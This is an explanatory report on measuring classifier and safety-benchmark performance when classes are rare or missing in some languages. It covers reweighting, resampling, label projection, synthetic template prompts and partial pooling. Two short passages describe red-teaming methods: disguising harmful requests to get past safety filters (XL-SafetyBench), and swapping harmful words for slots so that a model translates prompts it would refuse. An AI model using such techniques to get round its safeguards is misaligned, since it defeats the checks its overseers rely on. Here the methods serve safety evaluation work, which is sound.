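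Cui (2025), in *Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss*, fine-tuned three models on the English data with and without class weights:

| Model | Macro-F1 without weights | Macro-F1 with weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| RoBERTa | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| BART | 0.680 | 0.714 |

The weights helped every model, but the test had only 116 texts. BERT's F1 for anger rose from 0.58 to 0.65, and three more predictions of anger, two of them correct, could explain that. Its F1 for joy fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Cui concludes that the gains came mostly from frequent emotions and that rare ones benefited little.

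The formula in Cui's paper may be part of the reason. The model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each emotion, and the formula applies a rare emotion's weight both to texts that express it and to texts that do not. This gives the emotion more influence on training without making the model more likely to answer "yes". The AIhub article warns that such weights can even push a model towards never predicting the rare class, and suggests weighting only the texts that express it. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) compares the two versions as separate methods.

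Hanif, Yulianrifat and colleagues (2025), in *University of Indonesia at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, worked on all 28 languages. They compared focal loss with asymmetric loss, which reduces the penalty only for easy "no" answers, and found no significant difference (p = 0.875). This is weak evidence that the two losses are equally good, because the published test statistic implies that the team compared only four pairs of results, and with four pairs this test cannot give a p-value below 0.125.

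The choice of model mattered more. Classifiers built on BGE, a model that turns texts into vectors, had an average macro-F1 of 47.3% on the development data, compared with 37.7% for fully fine-tuned models. The BGE classifiers used class weights, but the team's best system still scored only 0.136 in Emakhuwa, the hardest language, which is less than the 0.163 that a model gets by answering "present" for every emotion. *JNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) describes a system that competed with the top teams, but it also lists incomplete handling of label imbalance among its limitations.

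### Undersampling the test set

Suppose a tester balances the test for language B by keeping all 30 hateful posts and drawing 30 of the 970 neutral ones at random. The model still catches 24 hateful posts and flags about a tenth of the neutral ones, which is now three on average.

| | All of language B | Undersampled test |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and neutral posts | 30 and 970 | 30 and 30 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.89 |
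| 95% interval for recall | 62.7% to 90.5% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 95% interval for the false positive rate | 8.3% to 12.0% | 3.5% to 25.6% |

Precision more than quadruples although the model is the same. The tester has also discarded most of the evidence about false alarms. In about one draw in 25, the 30 neutral posts would include none of the 97 false alarms, and precision would be 100%.

Researchers often keep every item of a rare class and discard part of the common one, a practice Brabec and Machlica described in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018). This may be reasonable for training, but in a test set it makes precision and F1 too high.

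Undersampling can also be a poor choice when the tester aims for a realistic mix. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) tested how well an image classifier recognised one kind of lizard, which appeared in one of every 1,000 images. They used the full set to calculate what the classifier's precision would be if the lizard appeared in one of every 100, then built 30 reduced sets of 5,000 images with that mix. The precision-recall curves from the reduced sets varied considerably, even though 5,000 images would be enough for many balanced tests. They recommend keeping every item and adjusting the score.

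Oversampling the test set can make the recall estimate look more precise than it is. If the tester copies the hateful posts in B until there are 970, precision is again 0.89 and no neutral posts are lost. But software that treats the copies as separate posts would report an interval for recall of 77% to 82%, when the 30 real posts support only 63% to 91%. Collot and colleagues reject both methods for labelled sets used to test judges, because downsampling wastes expensive labels and oversampling distorts the data.

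### Recomputing precision at a common prevalence

A tester can measure recall and the false positive rate on the full test, then calculate what precision would be at any other prevalence. For A and B, a natural choice is their average prevalence, 16.5%. Precision is then 0.165 × 0.80 / (0.165 × 0.80 + 0.835 × 0.10) = 0.61 in both languages, and F1 for "hateful" is 0.69, instead of 0.79 in A and 0.32 in B.

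Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed an equivalent formula that gives false alarms a different weight. They worked at the payments company Worldline, where the share of fraudulent payments can change greatly from day to day. To match A's prevalence of 30%, the formula counts each false alarm in B as (0.03 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.97) = 0.072. The 97 false alarms then count as 7, and B's precision is 24 / 31 = 0.77, the same as A's. On a set of credit card payments in which 0.17% were fraudulent, the formula gave almost the same results as undersampling 1,000 times and averaging.

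Opitz describes a version for any number of classes. The tester multiplies the counts for each gold label by total items / (number of classes × items in that class), which gives every class the same total. The class weights in training use the same formula, but here it changes the confusion matrix and not the model. Testers could apply it to AfriHate's three classes in each language before calculating macro-F1.

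The correction makes the scores comparable, but it adds no hateful posts to B. Combining the ends of the 95% intervals for recall and FPR, as Brabec and colleagues do for precision, gives a corrected F1 range of 0.63 to 0.75 in A and 0.56 to 0.78 in B. In an example from the same paper, recall is 60% ± 6 points and the FPR is 0.1% ± 0.05 points. At a prevalence of about 0.15%, the resulting range for precision is 31 points wide.

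The choice of p can also change which model wins. The stricter model from earlier in this report catches 21 of the 30 hateful posts in B and raises only 10 false alarms:

| Prevalence of "hateful" | F1, original model | F1, stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (language B) | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 30% (language A) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 50% (balanced test) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On a balanced test set, the original model would have the higher F1, although it raises almost ten times as many false alarms in B. Brabec and colleagues found the same kind of reversal and point out that a researcher could pick whichever prevalence favours a new method. They recommend plotting F1 over a range of prevalences instead of reporting one value.

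Siblini and colleagues suggest setting p close to the prevalence users will encounter. They compared scores on four datasets where the class of interest made up less than 1% of the items. When they recalculated F1 and the precision-based areas at a prevalence of 50%, the resulting model rankings were closer to AUROC's than to those from the original scores. A tester who chose F1 to give false alarms more weight would lose that advantage.

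In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to look for patterns inside a language model that match topics such as "baseball". Some tags are much more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores are not comparable across tags, and they recalculated F1 at a prevalence of 0.1% for every tag. This correction does nothing about chance variation, so they also dropped tags with too few posts, settling on a minimum of 50. Their results were particularly sensitive to both the prevalence and the minimum they chose.

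### When the posts themselves differ

The common-prevalence formula assumes that a model's recall and false positive rate would stay the same if only the proportion of hateful posts changed. This is reasonable when two test sets differ only in that proportion, but it fails when the search for hateful posts also affected what kinds of posts the testers found.

In NaijaHate's random sample of 30,000 tweets, about 48 were hateful, and 94% of those contained none of the keywords used to collect the team's first sample. Recall on the keyword sample therefore measures how well a model finds only a small part of all hate speech. The average precision of the team's models was 83% to 90% on the enriched samples and 34% on random tweets. Lower prevalence explains part of this fall, and the formula that adjusts for prevalence can correct for that part but not for the difference in wording.

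Tonneau and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the targets of hate. Political hate was more common in HateDay than in academic datasets for two thirds of their 12 samples, which covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Detectors did better where the targets in academic datasets matched those of real hate speech, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance was not significantly correlated with the amount of labelled data. With only 12 samples these correlations are rough, but they suggest that a dataset needs the right kinds of hateful posts as well as the right number.

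### Enriched sampling

A random sample has the right mix of wording and targets, but finding enough rare cases this way takes a lot of labelling. HateDay's Kenyan sample of 20,000 tweets, for example, contained only 31 hateful ones. Enriched sampling finds more of the rare class with the same amount of labelling, and weights then correct the score for the oversampling.

Suppose that a team has 100,000 posts, of which 3,000 are hateful. A screening tool flags 5,000 posts, and 2,400 of these are hateful. The other 600 hateful posts are among the 95,000 that the tool did not flag. The team can afford to label 1,000 posts, so it draws 500 from each group:

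| | Flagged by the tool | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Posts labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Posts that each labelled one represents | 10 | 190 |
| Hateful posts found, on average | 240 | about 3 |
| Estimated hateful posts in the group | 2,400 | 570 |

The team finds about 243 hateful posts, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30. The estimated total is 2,970, close to the true 3,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged posts, because finding one more or one fewer hateful post among them changes the estimate by 190, or about 6%. In about 4% of such samples, the team would find no hateful posts among the unflagged ones and would conclude that the tool had missed nothing.

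The weights matter even more for the scores of a model. Suppose the team tests a model that catches 80% of all the hateful posts but shares the tool's blind spots, catching 90% of the hateful posts that the tool flagged and 40% of the rest. In the sample it would catch 216 of the 240 flagged hateful posts and probably one or two of the other three:

| Unflagged hateful posts caught, of 3 | Recall without weights | Recall with weights |
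|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 73% |
| 1 | 89% | 79% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 90% | 92% |

The unweighted recall is about nine points too high, and it would be stable from one sample to the next. Weighting brings the estimate close to the true value on average, but it then varies a lot because it depends heavily on three posts. Another model that catches 80% of the hateful posts in both groups would score about 80% either way, so an unweighted test would rank the model with the blind spots well ahead of an equally good one.

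The false positive rate (FPR) needs the same weights. About 260 of the labelled neutral posts resemble hate speech closely enough that the tool flagged them. Such posts make up a third of the neutral posts in the sample but less than 3% of those in the full collection. If the tested model also misclassifies them as hate speech, its unweighted FPR will be much too high.

The team could reduce the uncertainty by labelling more unflagged posts. With 100 flagged and 900 unflagged posts, each unflagged post would stand for about 106 posts instead of 190. The team would find about 54 hateful posts instead of 243, but the result would depend less on any single post.

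Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, use a program to choose which posts to label. Their method, adaptive importance sampling, gives each item its own chance of selection. It then weights the chosen items to correct for how much more or less likely they were to be picked than in a random sample. After each batch of labels, the program re-estimates which items are likely to belong to the rare class and adjusts the chances for the next batch. The tester can calculate recall, precision, F1 and other scores from the weighted counts. The method matched or beat four alternatives, including random and stratified sampling, in six of seven tests. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with sampling from separate groups, like the flagged and unflagged posts above.

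All these methods require every relevant post to have some chance of selection. Keyword searches don't meet this requirement because posts without the keywords can never enter the sample, and reweighting cannot make up for their absence. AfriHate searched for likely hateful tweets, which helped it reach 100 test tweets per class, but its published test sets don't measure how models classify the hateful tweets that the search missed.

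### Empty cells

Oversampling and class weights cannot help with a class that has no items in a language, such as "disgust" in the English part of BRIGHTER. Enriched sampling can help only if the team has more unlabelled texts to search and some of them express disgust.

Recomputing the score at a common prevalence doesn't work either, because the formula requires recall, which can't be measured without texts in the category. If the false positive rate and the assumed prevalence are both 10%, precision could be anywhere from 0% to 53%, depending on recall.

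## Can translated or machine-written examples fill the gaps?

Translation can add examples of a rare category and give two languages the same mix of classes. Suppose a team translates the 1,000 posts in language A, 300 hateful and 700 neutral, into language B, and each translation keeps the label of its original. B then has 300 hateful posts instead of 30. Both languages have the same prevalence and baselines, so a gap between their F1 scores no longer comes from the mix of classes.

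Researchers call this label projection. It removes language-specific imbalance and fills every cell that the source language fills. But it also copies the source's unequal class totals, so a class that is rare or absent in the source becomes rare or absent in every language. In B, it makes 30% of the translated posts hateful, ten times the real rate. With unchanged error rates, the model's precision for "hateful" would be 0.77 on the translated posts but 0.20 on real posts in B.

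### Topic labels in 205 languages

*SIB-200* (2023) applies one set of topic labels to 205 languages and dialects. Its sentences come from Flores-200, a collection for testing machine translation, which consists of English sentences from Wikimedia sites and professional translations of them. Four of the researchers, all native English speakers, sorted 2,009 English sentences into 14 topics plus "uncategorized". Each translation inherited the label of its English sentence. These are the topics they kept:

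| Topic | All sentences, per language | Test sentences, per language |
|---|---|---|
| Science/technology | 252 | 51 |
| Travel | 198 | 40 |
| Politics | 146 | 30 |
| Sports | 122 | 25 |
| Health | 110 | 22 |
| Entertainment | 93 | 19 |
| Geography | 83 | 17 |

The researchers dropped topics with 80 sentences or fewer (business, disasters, crime, education and religion), as well as "nature", which overlapped too much with science and geography. A shortage of English sentences about crime thus removed that topic from all 205 languages, though a second version of the dataset keeps all 14 topics. In BRIGHTER, a shortage of English examples of "disgust" affected only English.

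Geography has 17 test sentences in every language. A model that gets 14 of them right has a recall of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 94%. Pooling the languages gives 3,485 geography items, but they are translations of the same 17 sentences.

The identical cells do make languages easier to compare. Always answering "science/technology" is right 25% of the time in every language, so all languages share the same baseline. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 76.6% in English and 48.7% on average, but its average for the five Nilotic languages was 10.1%, worse than that baseline. XLM-R, fine-tuned on each language in turn, scored 92.1% in English and 75.9% on average. A small neural network trained from scratch scored 59.9% in English and 62.8% on average. The topics are therefore about as easy to learn from scratch in other languages as in English, and most of the gap for the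 larger models probably reflects how much of each language they had already seen.

### Bible topics in 1,504 languages

Many small languages have a translated New Testament and little other text. *Taxi1500* (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2025) uses these translations to build a test in 1,504 languages. Crowd workers in the United States labelled 1,077 English verses by topic, with ten votes per verse. Because Bible translations line up verse by verse, the researchers could copy each verse's majority label to the same verse in every language.

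The largest topic, "recommendation", has 281 verses and the smallest, "violence", has 59. A tenth of the verses go into the test set, so each language has about six test verses on violence. One verse therefore changes recall on that topic by about 17 percentage points. The counts also vary slightly between languages because some translations are incomplete. The researchers kept any language with at least 900 of the verses, so a language can lack up to 177.

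The scores fluctuate because there are so few test items. The smaller version of XLM-R scored an F1 of 0.53 in English after training on 200 verses, 0.49 after 400, 0.51 after 600 and 0.71 after 860. The broad differences are more reliable. After training on English verses alone, the model averaged 0.51 in ten languages that it had seen in pretraining and 0.14 in ten that it had not. Training on 860 verses in each target language raised these averages to 0.59 and 0.45.

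Agreement among the workers who labeled the verses was 0.44. Keeping only verses with at least nine matching votes would have raised it to 0.83 but left only 233 verses. If the mix of topics stayed the same, about 13 of those would concern violence.

### Labels that change in translation

Label projection assumes that a hateful post stays hateful after translation. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested this with a language model as judge. The judge gave 92.6% of translated prompts the same label, harmful or benign, as their English source. It judged 6.7% of the harmful English prompts benign after translation. If the same share of the 300 translated hateful posts in B stopped being hateful, about 20 would be mislabeled, and a perfect model would have a measured recall of 93%.

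The true rate of change could be lower or higher, because the judge agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. If its errors were independent, it would label the two versions of a prompt differently in about 20% of the pairs, even with perfect translations. It did so in only 7.4%, so it must repeat most of its mistakes in both languages. The researchers therefore treat the figure as a rough indication and have released the changed items for people to check.

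*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation systems can introduce toxic content or hide it. The newer *Omnilingual MT* (2026) covers four translation systems and 207 languages, and concludes that all four largely preserve the toxicity of the source. But it measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and flagged only translations that added toxicity, so it would miss a hateful post that became milder.

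Some translations are poor. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) examines FLORES+, a benchmark from the same family as the source of *SIB-200*, in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. Human raters found that many translations fell short of the benchmark's claimed 90% quality standard, and that many source sentences were too specialised and too closely tied to the English-speaking world.

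### One set of items, one set of errors

Translating the same items into every language also copies any labelling mistakes into every language. Agreement among the four annotators of *SIB-200* was 0.44. For a sentence about the heart as the major organ of the circulatory system, two chose "science" and two chose "health". The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts. If one of the 17 geography sentences has the wrong label, a perfect model loses six points of recall in all 205 languages, and averaging over languages does not reduce the error.

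The same English source can also appear in several benchmarks. Onuoha and colleagues found that several French safety benchmarks use different translations of prompts from a common English pool, much as several Swahili datasets share the same tweets.

A model may have already seen the items in a translated test. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, had to exclude a paraphrase test, PAWS-X, from their results for two models because the models' developers had used it in training. A translated test is not new to a model that knows the English original. The gain from having seen the original is probably largest in languages that the model connects well with English, which would widen the gaps between languages.

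### A quality check can make the cells uneven again

Discarding bad translations removes more items in some languages than in others. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a safety test in ten African languages, built from English questions by experts in six African countries. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models wrote one dialogue that follows the policy and one that violates it. Google Translate then translated the policies and dialogues.

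A GPT-based tool scored each translation in the test set. One native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo reviewed 20 items, and the team concluded that translations scoring above 70 preserved the meaning. The team then discarded every pair of policy and dialogue in which either part scored lower.

| Language | Average policy score | Test pairs before | Test pairs after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
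| Ewe | 95.3 | 345 | 345 | 100% |
| Swahili | 93.3 | 435 | 435 | 100% |
| Zulu | 82.9 | 344 | 318 | 92% |
| Hausa | 66.4 | 468 | 278 | 59% |
| Yorùbá | 54.3 | 317 | 144 | 45% |
| Nyanja | 48.6 | 144 | 39 | 27% |
| Igbo | 42.6 | 388 | 98 | 25% |

The policies were the problem, since Hausa dialogues averaged 93.3, not far below the Swahili average of 97.0. The remaining Nyanja test has 39 pairs across four subject areas and two outcomes, or about five per combination. The tested models misclassified 44% of the Nyanja pairs when both policy and dialogue were in Nyanja, compared with 24% in Swahili. For a single model, an error rate of 44% on 39 pairs has a 95% interval of about 29% to 59%.

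The dataset's makers removed the weak Hausa pairs from the test set, but scoring was expensive, so they scored only that set and kept 1,656 Hausa training entries unchecked. If the training entries are of similar quality, about 40% of them would have failed. Onuoha and colleagues are therefore only partly right to cite the Hausa policies as text that was released despite falling below its makers' own threshold. The makers also describe a second rule, which excludes any language whose average score falls below 70. They applied it only to Tumbuka, although Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Xhosa and Yorùbá also had average policy scores below 70.

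The scores may be unreliable where nobody checked the translations. Ewe has the highest policy score, but no Ewe speaker reviewed the translations, and the models made the most errors on Ewe dialogues when the policies were in English. The models may be weak in Ewe, or the scoring tool may be weak in it and miss mistakes.

### Categories that exist in only one country

Native speakers can adapt a translation instead of only correcting it. RTP-LX, a set of toxicity prompts that native speakers adapted to the local culture, has about 1,100 prompts each in Swahili and French, according to Onuoha and colleagues. The cells stay about the same size and the wording becomes more natural. But the list of harms still comes from the English original, so it leaves out harms with no English counterpart. Adapted prompts can also be hard to score. On the Hausa part of TukaBench, which native speakers edited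 after machine translation, a model judge agreed with people only 69.4% of the time.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not use the same items for every country, so that it can cover local harms. It pairs ten countries with one language each and has five broad categories of harm. Each category has five subcategories shared by all countries and five specific to each country. South Korea, for example, has one for fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit. A language model with web search proposed the local subcategories and wrote the harmful requests, and two native speakers per country then made the final selection.

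For each of the 50 subcategories, the team kept three requests and disguised each in three ways to get past safety filters, which gives 450 prompts per country. Every subcategory has nine prompts in every country, so the counts are as even as those of a translated benchmark. But they are even because the team set a quota, so they don't show how common a harm such as *jeonse* fraud is. The nine prompts also come from only three requests, which is little evidence about any single harm.

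On average, ten leading models of early 2026 gave unsafe answers to 34.5% of the American prompts and 57.0% of the Emirati ones. Choi and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the effect of language from that of country. The prompts for one country may also be harder than those for another. Comparing models within one country avoids this problem.

### Filling templates

Multilingual HateCheck is a test suite in which native speakers of ten languages wrote hateful sentences and similar-looking harmless ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used public suites of this kind to test five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I hate [group]",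 that a program or a writer can fill in many ways. Sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers sampled whole templates rather than single sentences when computing confidence intervals.

In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used language models to do this on a much larger scale. A well-aligned model often refuses to translate a harmful prompt, so they removed the harmful words first:

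1. A model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with named slots.
2. It translates the harmless template and writes two paraphrases of it.
3. It fills the slots of each version in five ways, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts per original in each language.
4. It also writes versions with harmless fillings, and versions with local groups, events or institutions from a list for that language.
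5. A second model checks the results.

The team produced 216,486 prompts in 60 languages from 200 English prompts. A larger set began with 2,500 English prompts and has more than 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages.

The ordinary fillings are varied. In the smaller set, the number of distinct harmful fillings per language ranges from 2,731 (Basque) to 4,387 (Yorùbá), and no single filling makes up more than 0.9% of a language's total. After an adjustment for word endings, variety did not differ significantly between high-resource and low-resource languages.

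The local fillings are far less varied. In the larger set, they come from lists of 19 to 68 entries per language. The table below gives the effective number of entries, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of fillings that use a given entry. This is the number of equally common entries that would give the same variety.

| Language | Local entries available | Slots filled with them | Effective number | Share of the five most used |
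|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65 | 2,459 | 38.8 | 31% |
| German | 39 | 3,687 | 22.2 | 45% |
| Yorùbá | 27 | 2,317 | 17.7 | 52% |
| Russian | 21 | 2,136 | 11.6 | 69% |
| Swahili | 19 | 2,760 | 10.4 | 77% |

Swahili has more filled slots than French, but five entries account for more than three quarters of them. Zulu has no list of local entries, so its cell for local harms is empty.

The number of original prompts is the main limit. In the smaller set, privacy and property harms make up 0.5% of the prompts, or roughly 1,080. Each original produced about 1,080 prompts, so these probably all come from one English prompt. In the larger set, only 20 originals concern disability, but with 15 variants each they could still give 300 prompts in every language. By comparison, eight of AfriHate's 15 languages have no hateful tweets marked as targeting disabled people.

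Those 300 prompts are not 300 independent tests. If each original has m variants and the results on variants of the same original have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With n = 300, m = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / 8, or about 38. Adding more variants of the same 20 templates could never raise it above 20 / 0.5 = 40. Variants are still worth having. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing one filling per template missed about half of the templates that could elicit an unsafe answer.

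The labels also need checking. Each prompt keeps the harm category of its English original, even though a local slur can make the prompt more severe. In a small study, fluent speakers of 11 languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. A model that refused exactly the prompts the speakers thought harmful would therefore be scored as refusing about a third of the harmless requests. The checks also left uneven counts across languages, with 1,326 harmless fillings in Japanese and 251 in Armenian in the smaller set.

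### Scores on synthetic and natural items

Direct comparisons of scores on synthetic and natural items from the same rare class are hard to find. In the closest large study, Rajaee and colleagues machine-translated the English test sets of four benchmarks into 198 languages and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on human translations, where these existed. The difference averaged about 2.6 points, and the order of the languages was similar, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.99.

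Scores for individual languages could differ much more. On XCOPA, a two-choice test of everyday reasoning, XLM-R scored 49% on the human translation into Quechua and 59% on the machine translation. In Swahili, it scored 66% on the human translation and 58% on the machine translation. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that higher scores may come from "translationese", the slightly unnatural wording typical of translated text, and lower ones from poor translations. Both versions were translated from English, and the tasks test reasoning and paraphrase, so the study didn't test how models handle a rare category in text that people wrote in their own language.

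When Geng and colleagues added machine-written true claims to M4FC, the F1 of two prompted models changed by at most 3 points in English. Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic and local fillings in otherwise identical prompts. The two kinds produced unsafe answers about equally often, but often on different prompts, so similar average scores can hide different weaknesses. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of filling, about 45% occurred only with local ones.

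Adding synthetic items to a small natural class can hide poor recall on the natural items. Suppose a team adds 270 translated posts to the 30 hateful posts in language B, and the model catches 243 of the translated posts (90%) but only 18 of the natural ones (60%). Its recall on all 300 is 87%, with a 95% interval of 83% to 90%. The interval is narrow because there are many posts, but nine tenths of them are translations, so a moderator in B would probably see much lower recall. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the gap, although the interval for the natural posts would run from about 42% to 75%.

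## What can be reported about a category with almost no data in a language?

Some cells stay nearly empty because nobody can find more examples and a translation would measure something else. Suppose that an invented language K has 1,000 posts, of which only 5 are hateful, and that a model catches 2 of them. The tester has five options for reporting the model's recall on hateful posts in K:

| Option | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
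|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score with its interval | 2 of 5, or 40% (12% to 77%) | All the evidence from K, unaltered | Any useful precision |
| Merge classes | One score for "hateful or abusive" | The language | The difference between the classes |
| Merge languages | 79% for A, B and K together | The class | Nearly all information about K |
| Estimate from other languages | 64% (45% to 81%) | A score for K that is usually closer to the truth | Independence from the other languages |
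| Write "not measured" | No score | A visible gap | The little that the five posts reveal |

### Merging and leaving out

Merging two classes is reasonable if users would treat them alike, as on a platform that hides both hateful and abusive posts. But the mix of the two can differ between languages. In AfriHate, "hateful or abusive" would contain 2,805 Yorùbá tweets, 95% of them abusive, and 4,010 Tigrinya tweets, 73% of them hateful. A model that caught every abusive tweet and no hateful ones would have a recall of 95% in Yorùbá and 27% in Tigrinya. Merging also counts every confusion between the two classes as correct.

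Merging languages works badly when one of them is much smaller, because the pooled score barely depends on the smaller one. Languages A and B have 330 hateful posts together, and the model catches 264, or 80%. If the tester adds the five hateful posts from K, the pooled recall is 78.8% if the model catches none of them and 80.3% if it catches all five.

Leaving out small groups is common well beyond multilingual testing. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) note in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* that testers tend to drop very small groups of people or combine them into an "other" category, so harm to those groups may go unnoticed. Readers also can't tell whether a blank cell stands for five items or none, which an entry such as "Not measured (5 posts)" would make clear.

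### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a language's own data with the results from other languages, and gives more weight to its own data as they grow. For recall in K, it takes four steps:

1. Measure recall in the languages with many hateful posts. Suppose the average is 70%.
2. Estimate how much true recall differs between languages. Measured scores vary more than true recall does, because chance adds to the variation, so the tester subtracts the part that chance would produce. Suppose that leaves a standard deviation of 10 points.
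3. Convert that spread into a number of imaginary posts: 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.10² − 1 = 20. The other languages then count as 20 posts, of which the model caught 14.
4. Add the real posts from K: (14 + 2) / (20 + 5) = 16 / 25 = 64%.

The result is a weighted average, with a weight of 5/25 on K's own 40% and 20/25 on the 70% from elsewhere. The next table keeps the measured recall at 40% and changes only the number of posts:

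| Hateful posts in the language | Caught | Raw recall | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | undefined | 70% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 49% |
| 500 | 200 | 40% | 41% |

The estimate for K depends heavily on the spread in step 2. If true recall varied by only 5 points between languages, the other languages would count as 83 posts and the estimate would be 68%. If it varied by 20 points, they would count as about 4 posts and the estimate would be 54%. A tester with only two or three well-covered languages can hardly estimate the spread.

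Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, because it describes both the items within each group and the groups themselves. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same calculation to language models, with subdomains of a topic in place of languages. Survey researchers use related methods for small regions and demographic groups. According to *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025), the intervals from these methods can be narrower than those computed from each group's data alone.

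Recall and the false positive rate are better to pool than precision or F1, which also change with prevalence. A tester can pool those two rates and then calculate F1 at a stated prevalence.

### Why the estimate can hide a gap

Partial pooling assumes that K resembles the languages that supplied the 70%, apart from ordinary variation between languages. When K has few posts, they can do little to correct a wrong assumption. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square error) of both methods on five hateful posts, for three possible values of K's true recall:

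| True recall in K | Raw score | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 22 points | 9 points |
| 40% | 22 points | 24 points |

For a language close to the average, partial pooling is far more accurate than the raw score. If the model's true recall in K is 40%, the two methods have similar errors, but the raw score is too high about as often as it is too low, while the pooled estimate is almost always too high. The pooled estimate's 95% interval, 45% to 81%, also leaves out the true value, and in repeated tests of such a language the interval would contain it only about 8% of the time.

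Suppose recall is really 70% in the well-covered languages and 40% in several languages with five hateful posts each. Partial pooling adjusts estimates most where there is least data, so it would raise the second group's estimates to 64% on average. The 30-point gap would then look like 6 points.

This is a realistic case, because models tend to be worse in languages with few resources. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages and sorted the languages into five resource levels. The average score rose with each level, from 0.42 at the lowest to 0.70 at the highest. An average taken mostly from well-resourced languages would therefore be too high for K.

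A tester can reduce the problem by pooling K with similar languages. If those averaged 45%, with the same weight of 20 posts, the estimate for K would be (9 + 2) / 25 = 44% instead of 64%. Changing the comparison group therefore moves the estimate by 20 points, as much as the results on the five posts could. With the original group, the estimate would be 56% if the model caught none of the five and 76% if it caught them all. Similar languages often lack data too. An estimate for self-harm in Hausa, for example, would have to rely on French or on the adapted translations in Swahili.

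### A test on small groups of patients

Herlihy and colleagues tested a related method on records of about 74,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, using a simple model that predicted who would return within 30 days. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and split each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight of the groups had fewer than 10 people, and nearly half had fewer than 25. The researchers could compare each estimate from a sample with the score on all the records, which they treated as the right answer.

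Structured regression estimates each group's score from an overall level and adjustments for race, age, gender and the particular combination of the three. It penalises large adjustments, so only those well supported by the data have much effect. With no penalty, it returns the raw scores, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same score. In a multilingual benchmark, the adjustments would be for the language, the class and the combination of the two.

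The estimates from structured regression were much closer to the true values than the raw scores were, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. A form of partial pooling did about as well. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

The method's weakness appeared in a second experiment, on the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems. The raw error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women. Structured regression pulled both groups' estimates towards the average, which made the gap look smaller. The pull was stronger when the researchers averaged the scores from the 4,282 audio clips into one score for each of the 105 speakers, which is the more cautious analysis because clips from one speaker are not independent.

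Herlihy and colleagues also detected no difference between the patient groups in the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. They attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as proof of equal performance. The same caution applies to a multilingual table in which all the recalls look similar after pooling. The researchers tested the method in only two domains, neither multilingual, and advise further checks before using it elsewhere.

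### Hierarchical models for language models

Interest in hierarchical models for AI evaluation is recent. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting them to test results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with other ways of analysing grouped results. The hierarchical models gave less biased estimates on question-answering benchmarks and the most stable estimates on a benchmark of AI agents, but the paper notes that they remain largely absent from AI evaluation. Keller and colleagues found that a related type of model gave nearly the same scores as simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. That model also rests on more assumptions, though testers can check some of them.

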